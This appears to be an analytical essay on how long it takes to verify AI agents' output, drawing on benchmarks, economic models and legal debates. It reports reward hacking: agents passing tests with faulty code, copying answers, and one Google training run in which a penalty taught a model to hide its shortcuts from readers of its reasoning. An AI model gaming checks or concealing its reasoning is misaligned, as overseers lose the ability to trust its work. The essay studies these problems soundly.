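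McAleese and colleagues report that people find more mistakes with a critic's help, not that they find them faster. A critic saves time only if the rater stops doing something else. Suppose an analyst takes 20 minutes to read a market report, and a critic makes five comments that each take two minutes to check. Reading the report and checking the comments takes 30 minutes. Checking only the comments takes ten, but the analyst then misses everything the critic missed.

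CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code, whereas newer systems examine changes to large projects. A recent example is FrontierCode, a set of coding tasks that Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, created for testing agents. The tasks come from open-source projects, and the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, write the tasks and the marking criteria. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe asking Devin to find ways of getting a good mark for bad code, so that the maintainers could close these loopholes.

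For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), people and automated systems also reviewed the model answers, which started as changes that the projects had already accepted. In one of these changes, an agent found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the project's maintainers after a person confirmed it. By the end, 80% of the model answers differed from the code the project had originally accepted. AI reviewers can evidently find mistakes that experienced maintainers have missed. But the experts still spent over 40 hours on each task, so Cognition seems to have used the help more to raise its standards than to save time.

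### Labels from a model instead of a person

A developer can also replace most human judgements with AI feedback. A model reads two outputs and a description of what makes one better, and its choice goes into the training data as if a person had made it. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a well-known version from 2022, a model uses a written list of principles to judge which answer is less harmful. People write the instructions and check a sample of the results.

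AI feedback is very cheap. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a small reasoning model, o3-mini, could process about 52 million tokens, or fragments of text, for $66. Two market reports and the relevant parts of their sources might come to 30,000 tokens, so comparing the reports would cost about four cents at that price. Twenty minutes of an analyst's time, at $100 an hour, costs $33, which is over 800 times as much. If the model cost ten times as much per token, the analyst would still cost over 80 times as much as the model.

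How often AI feedback agrees with people depends on the task. In the RLTHF experiment, GPT-4o matched 75% to 79% of the human labels. People also disagree with each other. Wu and colleagues' raters, who had read the books, agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time about which of two model-written summaries was better. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but GPT-4o may have been almost as reliable as a second person.

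A model's mistakes are more of a problem than the agreement rate suggests, because the model tends to repeat them. Suppose a model picks the worse of two market reports in 20% of pairs, and half of these errors come from a consistent preference for confident prose. Taking the majority answer from three runs reduces the error rate only to about 13%, and more runs can't bring it below 10%. With independent human raters, the error rate keeps falling as the developer adds more.

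The agent would then learn through over-optimisation to write confidently whether or not the evidence supports it. McAleese and colleagues warn that AI assistance could remove some human biases from the labels but add consistent new ones.

The risk is greater when the agent and the judge come from the same model. If that model has no information that a smelter has closed, the agent may write a false premise that assumes it is open, and the judge will probably give the work a good mark. Economists have a similar worry about firms that use AI to check AI. A judge from another company might help, but models trained on much the same text are likely to share many gaps in their information.

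People therefore still have to look for the AI judge's blind spots, including in cases that it doesn't mark as doubtful. If the AI judge makes a particular kind of mistake on one report in 50, a person has to judge about 150 randomly chosen reports to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 20 minutes each, this takes 50 hours.

### Rubrics that an AI grader applies

An AI judge is more reliable when an expert has written a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually with a weight for each. *PaperBench* uses rubrics to measure whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference by writing and running all the code themselves.

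An expert took several full days to write the rubric for each paper, in collaboration with one of the paper's own authors, and several weeks passed before everyone had approved it. The rubric starts from the paper's main results and divides each into smaller and smaller requirements, until a person who knew the paper could check any one of them in under 15 minutes. For example, a criterion might require the code to train a certain model with the settings given in the paper's appendix. The grader gives each of the smallest requirements 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Every larger requirement then receives the weighted average of its parts,

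$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of part $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The score at the top is the agent's mark for the whole paper.

The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these smallest requirements, or about 416 per paper. In early trials, an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. At 30 hours and $100 an hour, that would cost $3,000. The AI grader costs $66 per attempt, or about 16 cents per requirement. It grades each requirement separately, using the paper, the rubric and the ten files from the agent's work that seem most relevant. An attempt by OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400 in computing, so AI grading adds only about a sixth to the bill.

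Starace and colleagues tested several graders on five partial replications that people had already marked by hand. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a grader's passes that are deserved with the share of deserved passes that it awards. The best possible score is 1.

| Grader | F1 score | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
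| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

Paying 13 times as much for o1 improved the score by only 0.01. All of these models are now old, and the researchers expected graders to improve. But o3-mini got 17% of the requirements wrong, which can distort the final marks. If the grader were as likely to pass an unmet requirement as to fail a met one, and all requirements had equal weight, work that deserved 20% would get about 30%, and work that deserved 80% would get about 70%. The grader would still rank the better work higher, but the gap would shrink by a third. The real errors can't have been this even, because a grader that passed 17% of unmet requirements would not have given one of the weaker agents 2.6% overall.

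A greater concern for training is that none of the five test cases came from an agent learning to please the grader. Starace and colleagues recommend testing graders on work designed to fool them. The FrontierCode team does something like this with its rubrics. Each task's writer plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with wrong or incomplete code. The writer also produces a correct solution quite different from the model answer, to check that the rubric accepts it. Four more solutions of varying quality test whether the marks spread out properly. Other experts and a Cognition researcher then review the task, and most tasks go back for revision several times.

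The 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode took over 40 hours each, or more than 6,000 hours in total, which would cost at least $600,000 at $100 an hour. This can still be economical if the agent attempts the same task many times. An expert who spends 20 minutes on each market report could judge 120 of them in 40 hours, so a rubric that took 40 hours to write saves the expert time if the agent writes thousands of drafts on one question during training. If every report answers a different question, the expert has to find criteria that apply to all of them, such as whether each figure has a source, and these are likely to miss what is particular to each report.

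### Tests and the code that passes them

A developer doesn't need an AI judge when a program can check the result. In training with verifiable rewards, the agent might receive a reward of 1 if its code passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. People still have to write the tests, and the agent can exploit anything the tests leave out.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, studied how much tests leave out. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in open-source software and tests decide whether each fix works. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers judged about half of the fixes that had passed the tests not good enough to merge into the project.

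That figure already allows for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were. METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. After this adjustment, the share of fixes that the maintainers accepted was still on average 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests.

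Many of the rejections were for poor code quality, such as unnecessarily long code or a style that did not fit the project. Other fixes broke something elsewhere in the software, and some did not solve the original problem, even though they had passed the tests. Acceptable fixes rarely failed the tests. METR also had the maintainers review 31 fixes that had failed, covering 27 problems, and they found an acceptable fix for only one problem.

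The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and more recent models may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises a fix after hearing the maintainer's objections. For these reasons, METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The result is better evidence of the limits of tests, because training an agent only to pass them does not reward it for writing code that a maintainer would want to keep.

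Tests can still save maintainers a lot of reading. If 60 out of 100 fixes pass the tests and a maintainer would merge 30 of those, the maintainer has 60 fixes to review instead of 100. But that still means reading two fixes for every one worth merging, and the remaining fixes are harder to judge because any faults they have are ones the tests didn't catch.

Lu and colleagues give an example of such a fault. In one FrontierCode task, the agent must write a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first and printed the rest directly to the same place. The output is correct, so an ordinary test would pass. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there. The maintainer considered this reason enough to reject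 the code.

FrontierCode turns some of these judgements into automatic checks. One check limits which files the agent may change, so that it does not rewrite unrelated code. Another runs the agent's tests on the original, faulty software. They should fail there, because a test that passes can't have detected the fault. Good solutions may use different names for the same function, so a language model can adjust tests to fit the agent's code before they run. For qualities such as readability, an AI grader compares the code with the maintainer's written criteria. The maintainer marks some criteria as essential, and work that fails any one of them scores zero.

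Cognition made the second version stricter by adding requirements that a careful programmer would infer. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists elsewhere, the agent has to fix both. When Cognition released this version in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%. The following month, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores measure progress towards code that maintainers would accept, but they cover only the kinds of fault that the maintainers thought of when writing the criteria.

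An agent can also pass a test by copying the answer. Solutions to problems in public software are often on the internet, so the benchmark described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* gave a score of zero to runs that had looked them up. In *PaperBench*, where agents were not allowed to use the original researchers' code, Starace and colleagues disqualified ten of 646 runs for using forbidden sources.

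Automatic penalties have similar gaps. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had mainly taught the model not to write about shortcuts, which made them harder to find for a person reading its reasoning. For this reason, Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

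### Proof checkers

Mathematics has the most reliable automatic checks. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. A proof of 100,000 lines therefore needs no more human checking than one of 100 lines. Unlike a set of tests, which tries only some of the possible inputs, the program confirms that the statement holds in every case. A developer can give an agent a formal statement and reward it when the program accepts its proof.

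A person does have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. For example, the twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Someone might try to write it as follows: for every number $N$, there are two different primes $p$ and $q$, both larger than $N$, with

$$p - q \le 2.$$

This statement has an error that is easy to miss. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. If $p$ is 11 and $q$ is 97, then $p - q$ is 0, so the pair counts. Any two large primes meet the condition if $q$ is the larger one, and the proof takes only a few lines. The checker accepts the proof because it is valid, but the result has nothing to do with twin primes.

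Finding a mistake of this kind requires someone who knows both the mathematics and the formal language to read the statement and every definition it depends on. This may be quick for a well-known problem but slow for one that needs new definitions. If a model translates 10,000 textbook problems into Lean for training and a mathematician spends five minutes checking each translation, the checking takes about 830 hours. The mathematician can concentrate on statements that the agent proves surprisingly easily, since these may be trivial because of a translation mistake. Such a mistake rewards the agent for a trivial proof, whereas one that makes a statement false only wastes computing time.

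Few of the tasks people give agents can be stated this precisely. A program can check that each price in a market report matches its source and that the sums are right, but it can't confirm that the forecast is a sensible reading of the evidence. If automatic checks cut the time an analyst needs to judge a report from 20 minutes to 8, the 5,000 judgements needed for training still take about 670 hours.

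## How checking time limits the time automation saves

Checking time limits how much an agent can speed up a task. Suppose a market report takes an analyst four hours to write by hand. With an agent, the analyst spends five minutes writing instructions, waits five minutes for the draft and spends 20 minutes checking it. If nothing is wrong, the report takes 30 minutes instead of 240, so the work is eight times as fast. Fixing any problems adds time and reduces the speedup.

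More generally, let $H$ be the minutes a task takes by hand. With an agent, the worker spends $P$ minutes specifying the task, $L$ minutes waiting and $V$ minutes checking. Repairs can only add to this total, so

$$\text{speedup} \le \frac{H}{P + L + V}.$$

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) states it in this form. The ceiling applies however good the AI model is. If a new model writes the market report ten times as fast, in 30 seconds, the ceiling rises only from 8 to 9.4. If the model stays the same but the analyst can check the draft in ten minutes instead of 20, the ceiling rises from 8 to 12.

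The ceiling is a version of Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about computers with many processors. If processors can share the work that takes up a fraction $f$ of a program's running time, adding more of them can make the program at most $1/(1-f)$ times as fast. A program that spends a tenth of its time on steps that only one processor can do will never run more than ten times as fast. Specifying and checking similarly limit how much faster an agent can make the work. But the steps that limit a program were there from the start, whereas checking an agent's draft is partly new work, so the total $P + L + V$ can be greater than $H$. If an analyst could look up a price in two minutes but needs five to check the agent's answer, the agent makes the work slower.

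### Review times in GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks provides estimates for most of these quantities. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their real work. On the 220 public tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average, GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and another expert took 109 minutes to assess it. The ceiling is therefore

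$$\frac{404}{4.5 + 109} \approx 3.56.$$

Even a model that finished instantly could not raise the speedup above 3.7. When OpenAI announced the benchmark, it said that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure includes only the model's own time.

The actual saving also depends on $w$, the share of drafts that are good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues consider two ways of working. In the first, the expert reviews one draft and, if it isn't good enough, does the task by hand. This takes on average

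$$L + V + (1-w)H$$

minutes. In the second, the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is acceptable. That takes $1/w$ attempts on average, so the expected time is $(L+V)/w$. The table gives the speedup for each. The last three rows assume GPT-5's drafting time.

| Model | Acceptable drafts | One draft, then redo by hand | New drafts until one is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
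| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.12× | 1.39× |
| Hypothetical | 80% | 2.1× | 2.8× |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.3× | 3.0× |
| Perfect model | 100% | 3.56× | 3.56× |

With either method, the expert saves time only if $w$ is greater than $(L+V)/H$, which is about 28% here. GPT-4o wrote 327 times as fast as the experts, but so few of its drafts were acceptable that using it would have slowed the experts down.

The score for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026), which also lists 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a stronger model that September, gives no GDPval score. The newer scores count a tie with the human expert as a success. Patwardhan and colleagues define $w$ as the share of drafts that experts rated better than the human work, but their 39% probably includes ties too, because CoinGeek reported that GPT-5 "won or drew"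 38.8% of the time.

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the share of acceptable drafts more than doubled, and so did the speedup from reviewing one draft. Making every draft acceptable would raise that speedup only from 2.3 to 3.56. Any further gain would require faster review.

The figures for repeated attempts are less reliable, because the formula assumes that every new draft has the same chance of success on every task. If GPT-5 always succeeded at 39% of tasks and always failed at the rest, an expert who kept asking for new drafts would never finish the remaining tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the formula can also overestimate the time needed, because an expert who has seen one bad draft can write better instructions for the next and gets quicker at reviewing.

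The formula for one draft assumes that an expert who rejects a draft starts again from scratch. Lijo instead considers repair times from zero to a full 404 minutes, which put GPT-5's speedup between 1.12 and 3.56.

Further ratings from GDPval suggest that the actual speedup is well above the bottom of that range. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5 drafts that had lost to the human version. They rated about 29% of these drafts bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest either acceptable but weaker than the human work or better than it. The bad and catastrophic drafts make up 18% of all drafts, and if only those need redoing, the speedup is about 2.2. However, about one draft in 55 was catastrophic, meaning that it might insult a customer or give the wrong diagnosis, and the speedup estimate does not include the harm done if a reviewer misses one.

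The 109 minutes are how long experts took to grade the work, used here as an estimate of how long they would take to review it in an ordinary job. The graders were new to the task, compared at least two pieces of work, and wrote detailed reasons for their choice, so somebody checking a draft for their own project could well be faster. But a grader only has to decide which version is better, which may take less time than confirming every figure. If a real review took half as long, the ceiling would be 6.8.

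The calculation leaves out the time it takes to specify the task, because GDPval's instructions already contain everything the model needs. Adding half an hour for this would lower the ceiling to 2.8. The calculation also leaves out the review of human work, which is common in many of these jobs. If the expert's own version also needed 109 minutes of review, the ceiling would rise to 4.5.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) reports that experts who did GDPval tasks with AI took about 23% less time than experts without it (a speedup of 1.3), counting the time they spent on prompting, waiting, review and correction. The experts with AI also seem to have done better work. An open-weight model, GLM 5.2, equalled or beat their work only about half as often as it equalled or beat the work of experts without AI, although another AI model judged the comparisons. Some of the time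 that AI could have saved may have gone into improving the work.

### How long it pays to check

So far $V$ has been fixed, but people can choose how long to check. Lijo works out how long a worker should check to minimise the total time lost, including the time someone else later spends dealing with a mistake.

Suppose a fraction $q$ of drafts contain a serious error. If there is one, finding it takes $\kappa$ minutes on average. A worker who checks for $V$ minutes then catches the error with probability

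$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}.$$

This formula comes from search theory, which Bernard Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. It describes somebody who searches steadily with no idea where the target is. Each further minute then has the same chance of success, given that the search has failed so far. Repairing an error that the worker finds takes $R$ minutes. An escaped error, which reaches whoever uses the work, costs $c$ minutes. The expected total is

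$$P + L + V + q\,[\,s(V)\,R + (1-s(V))\,c\,].$$

Another minute of checking finds an error with probability of about $(q/\kappa)e^{-V/\kappa}$, and each error found saves $c - R$ minutes. The worker should continue as long as the expected saving is more than the minute it takes:

$$\frac{q}{\kappa}\,e^{-V/\kappa}\,(c-R) > 1.$$

Setting $V = 0$ shows whether it's worth starting to check. It is if $q$ is above the threshold

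$$q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}.$$

Above the threshold, the best checking time is

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}.$$

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and dealing with one that was missed takes 600 (ten hours). The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table shows what the worker should do as the AI model improves.

| Drafts with a serious error | Best checking time | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
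|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5 |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 5 |
| 0.1% | none | 1 |

As long as checking is worthwhile, a better model gets the work done faster but leaves the same chance of an error in it. The worker stops checking when that chance has fallen to $q^\dagger$, which depends only on how hard errors are to find and how much harm they do. Koopman had already shown that the best search leaves the target equally likely to be in each place searched, and Lijo applies this result to AI.

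Checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, so each tenfold drop in the error rate saves 11.5 minutes, as long as checking is still worthwhile at the lower rate. If undetected errors were harmful enough to make checking worthwhile even at a 0.1% error rate, improving a model from 90% to 99% accuracy would save the worker as much time as improving it from 99% to 99.9%.

Making errors easier to find, by contrast, also reduces how many escape. Suppose an agent lists the source of each price beside it, and the average time to find an error halves to 2.5 minutes. With errors in 10% of drafts, the best checking time falls from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes, and escaped errors fall from 8.5 to 4.2 per 1,000 drafts. With errors in only 1% of drafts, the best checking time rises from 0.8 to 2.1 minutes, because checks that used to take too long are now worthwhile.

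A worker can safely skip checking only if they know that the error rate is below the threshold. In this example, they would have to check about 350 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident of that.

These results assume that a draft contains at most one error that matters and that repairs never introduce new errors. They also assume that the worker knows the true error rate, takes into account the full harm from escaped errors, and decides in advance how long to check. If the worker instead stops at the first error found, the number of escaped errors is no longer constant. It rises as the model improves, from 6.0 per 1,000 drafts when 30% contain an error to 8.4 when 2% do.

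The logarithmic rule also fails if the chance of finding an error follows a different curve. For example, a checker might find obvious mistakes at once and take far longer over subtle ones. Comparing 30 prices in a report follows another curve, because the checker eventually reaches the end of the list, and then no pricing error can escape. False alarms would add repair time that the calculation leaves out. Lijo has not tested whether escaped errors stay constant, as predicted, when people do the checking. People often miss things that rarely appear, so a better model could make the remaining errors harder to find.

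### Over-trust is faster and worse

Lijo gives the example of two analysts who each use AI to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. A study that measured only time would find the second analyst far more productive, because it would not account for the harm from the two wrong figures.

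A worker might skip checks like this because of over-trust, which means believing that an AI system errs less often than it does. Suppose the worker believes that the error rate is $q/m$ when it is really $q$. If the worker still checks a little, $m$ times as many errors escape, and the expected loss in total time is

$$\kappa\,(m - 1 - \ln m).$$

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 30% of drafts, but a worker thinks the rate is 3%. Under the same assumptions as before, the worker spends about 12 minutes less on each draft. But 85 errors escape per 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5, which adds 46 minutes of later work per draft, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

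Trusting an agent too little does much less harm than trusting it too much. A worker who thinks the error rate is ten times higher than it is loses seven minutes per draft, mostly on unnecessary checking. The exact figures depend on Koopman's formula, but however the chance of finding an error grows with time, a worker who expects fewer errors will check for the same time or less, and at least as many errors will escape.

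Lijo tested this with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the checker. Each brief gave three financial figures for each of three companies, and Lijo put one wrong figure into some of the briefs. The model could look up lines from the companies' accounts one at a time, and nine lookups covered every figure. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes spent and each missed error as ten hours lost. With those values, checking every line saves time overall if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

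When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but almost always made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and from 10% upwards it checked every line in all of them. Lijo's formula predicts a gradual increase in checking. Checking only some lines would have been useful, since a single lookup was enough to catch about a third of the errors.

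Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%, but told it the rate was 3%. The reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups on average, and wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. At the stated time values, using the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of losses from missed errors. In a further test, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the agent's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing.

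Errors escaped only when the reviewer never looked up a line that would have exposed the wrong figure. It corrected every error that it looked at. One would expect this from a model following its instructions, because 3% is below the rate at which a full check is worthwhile.

The experiment is therefore useful evidence about companies that use one AI system to check another, but not about people, who rarely receive an exact price for each minute of checking and each mistake. In those companies, a wrong estimate in the instructions could stop most of the checking.

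### When the worker does not pay for the mistake

A worker can also check too little even when they know the exact error rate, because other people may spend most of the time that an escaped error takes up. In the earlier example, that time is 600 minutes. If the worker spends only 60 of those minutes, checking saves them time only when the error rate is above 10%, rather than above 0.85%. A worker whose agent makes a serious error in 8% of drafts then spends the least time by checking nothing, and 80 errors escape per 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5.

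Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study this conflict in more detail. Their worker chooses $d$, the probability of giving a task to the AI system, and $s$, the effort that goes into checking the result. If checking reveals an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. The probability that the task ends well is

$$(1-d)\,p_w + d\,[\,p_a + (1-p_a)\,\varphi(s)\,p_w\,],$$

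where $p_w$ and $p_a$ are the success rates of the worker and the AI system, and $\varphi(s)$ is the chance that checking finds an error. The worker weighs success and failure against effort. The employer does the same, but usually has more to gain or lose from the outcome and bears only part of the effort.

For any given amount of checking, the worker's expected payoff is a straight line in $d$. Unless the line is flat, its highest point is at one end, so the worker should delegate either always or never. This leaves three options: doing the task by hand, delegating it and checking, or delegating it without checking. A tiny change in the worker's skill or the AI system's quality can make the worker switch from one to another.

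This example uses the values from Huang and colleagues' illustrations. A success is worth 8 points to the worker and 14 to the employer, and a failure loses them 6 and 12 respectively. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. The employer bears 30% of the worker's effort. A worker who checks with effort $s$ loses $s$ points and finds an error with probability $1 - 1/(1+2\alpha s)$, where $\alpha$ measures skill at checking. Ann and Ben are weak checkers with $\alpha = 0.1$, and Carla is a good one with $\alpha = 1$. Doing the task by hand takes 1.3 points of effort for Ann and 1.5 for Ben and Carla.

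| Worker | Best choice for the worker | Success rate | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Does the task by hand | 75% | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Ben | Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Carla | Delegates and checks | 81% | 4.2 | 8.7 |

Ann and Ben are almost identical, but Ben finds the work slightly harder. Ben would get 3.0 points from doing it by hand and gets 3.1 from delegating without checking. For that gain of a tenth of a point, the employer loses more than two points. Neither worker is careless or misinformed. Carla's skill at checking makes AI valuable to both Carla and the employer, and Huang and colleagues conclude that once workers can delegate, this skill matters more than speed at the task.

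A better AI system can leave the employer worse off. If its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, Ann also starts delegating without checking, because that now gives her 3.8 points instead of 3.2. The employer's payoff from her work falls from 7.1 to 6.2, since she would otherwise have succeeded 75% of the time. If the AI's success rate is still 65% but Ann believes it is 70%, she makes the same switch and the employer gets 4.9.

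Employers can change the worker's choice by paying for good results. A bonus of just over one point for each success would make Ben go back to working by hand, and the employer would keep about 6.3 points after paying it. Employers can also reward checking directly if they can observe it. Huang and colleagues find that the effects of both measures vary from worker to worker, so the same bonus may be too small for some and wasteful for others.

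These results come from theory, and the values in the example are illustrative. Huang and colleagues show that the sharp switches become gradual if delegation becomes more burdensome for the worker as they delegate more of the work. They also fit their equations to data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays both alone and with AI. Working alone, the clinician matched an expert panel on every finding in 17 cases. With AI, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The AI system alone matched the panel in 14. This is consistent with AI making the clinician's work faster and slightly worse, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to estimate the quantities in their equations, not as a test of the theory.

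### Whether checking cancels the gain in legal work

Some writers on law make the much stronger claim that checking uses up most of the time AI saves. *Caveat Lector* (2024) argued that having to verify every response largely defeats the purpose of using language models in legal practice. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, proposed a general rule that the need for manual checking rises correspondingly as AI makes legal work more efficient, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible.

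*Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj's short summary for general readers, calls this a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review. The argument starts from the fact that AI systems make things up and don't show how they reached an answer. Yuvaraj cites a study in which even AI tools made for law firms gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Lawyers have to stand by everything they produce, and courts have reprimanded many for citing cases that do not exist. Yuvaraj concludes that lawyers must check AI output exhaustively, and that checking becomes more important as they rely on AI more.

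*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj has no studies that time lawyers at work. It also argues that lawyers already check everything, including junior colleagues' memos, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing from scratch. The critique refers to a study of law firms but quotes no timings from it.

The time people already spend checking each other's work should be subtracted from the time spent checking an AI system's. If a lawyer would spend 20 minutes checking a colleague's draft and 30 checking an AI system's, only the extra ten minutes count against the AI system. A practising lawyer replied in the comments that invented cases are a new kind of problem. A lawyer can spend a long time looking for a case that does not exist, whereas cases found in textbooks and legal databases are at least real.

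Lijo's formula helps show when Yuvaraj's claim would hold. Suppose a legal brief takes 90 minutes to write by hand, and an AI draft takes ten minutes to specify and wait for. Suppose also that 17% of drafts contain a serious error, that each error takes ten minutes to repair if caught, and that a missed error wastes 100 hours.

| Average time to find an error | Best checking time | Total time with AI | Time saved |
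|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 27 minutes | 38 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 79 minutes | 90 minutes | none |

The seriousness of a mistake has less effect on checking time than one might expect. If an escaped error wastes 100 hours instead of ten, it adds only about 12 minutes of checking when errors take five minutes to find. Checking cancels the time saved when errors take a long time to find relative to the length of the whole task. Under the formula, a tool that makes fewer errors also needs less checking, which contradicts Yuvaraj's claim that checking must grow with efficiency. That claim holds only if professional duty requires a lawyer to check everything, however reliable the tool is. Even then, the gain disappears only if a full check takes about as long as doing the work.

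For some legal tasks, checking can take up most of the time that automation saves. A lawyer who must vouch for a summary of a 300-page transcript has to read the transcript, which is most of the work of summarising it. Similarly, a lawyer who must be sure that an AI system missed no relevant cases has to repeat the search. Drafting is a weaker example, because a lawyer who knows the client's business can probably read through a routine contract much faster than write one. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, which take little effort to check, from core legal work, which takes a lot.

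GDPval does not support the claim as a general rule for professional work. On average, review took 27% as long as doing the task, so it cancels the time saved only when most drafts are unusable, as GPT-4o's were. But an average over 44 occupations is weak evidence about any one legal task, and the calculation leaves out rare, very serious mistakes, which are Yuvaraj's main concern.

Lawyers also need to know how often a tool fails before they can safely check less. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a lawyer who, with no evidence of where an AI tool tends to go wrong, must either check everything or take a significant risk. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 allows less checking if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the tool's results, but it leaves the testing to lawyers. Few lawyers can test a tool properly, and the test results may not hold for long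 because developers keep changing the underlying models. Until somebody does that testing, a more accurate tool does not reduce a careful lawyer's checking time.

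## Spot checks, approvals and supervising several agents at once

If an agent writes 100 market reports a week, reading them all takes an analyst about 33 hours. Many firms will want to spend less time. They can audit a random sample of the reports, or have a person approve only the agent's riskier actions. One person can also supervise several agents and step in when one needs help.

### How many clean audits it takes

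Suppose a fraction $q$ of reports contain a serious error. The chance that $k$ randomly chosen reports are all clean is then $(1-q)^k$. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below some threshold $q^\dagger$, a firm needs a run of clean audits so long that an agent at the threshold would produce it only 5% of the time. This gives

$$k \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-q^\dagger)} \approx \frac{3}{q^\dagger}.$$

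In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of 0.85%, so the firm needs 352 clean audits. At 30 minutes each, they take 176 hours, or more than a month of full-time work.

An agent's error rate has to be well below the threshold for it to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is 0.5%, 352 audits have only a 17% chance of finding no errors. At 0.1%, the chance is 70%. If they find one error, the number of audits needed rises to about 560. An auditor who catches only four in five errors needs 440 clean audits instead of 352.

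This can still save time overall. Suppose an analyst who doesn't know the error rate assumes it is 10% and checks every report for 12.3 minutes, the best time at that rate in Lijo's example. Auditing 352 reports for 30 minutes each takes 104 hours longer than the usual checks. If the agent passes and the analyst stops checking, the firm recovers those hours after about 510 more reports. At 100 reports a week, the audits and the recovery take about two months in total.

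The agent may well change before then, and Lijo's calculation applies only to one model doing one kind of task. Producing 352 reports takes three and a half weeks. If a new version came out every five hours, Cursor's fastest rate for its coding agent, the agent would go through more than 100 versions in that time.

Old audits still have some value after an update, since most updates probably make an agent better or leave it much the same. So a firm could reasonably run a smaller test for serious deterioration. Ruling out an error rate of 5% takes 59 clean audits, or about 30 hours.

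A change in the kind of task is harder to deal with, partly because it is easy to overlook. If 35 of the 352 audited reports were about farm products and the rest about metals, the firm has good evidence about metals, but the 35 clean audits for farm products show only that the error rate there is probably below 8.2%. If clients start asking mostly about farm products, the overall error rate could rise a lot even though the agent hasn't changed.

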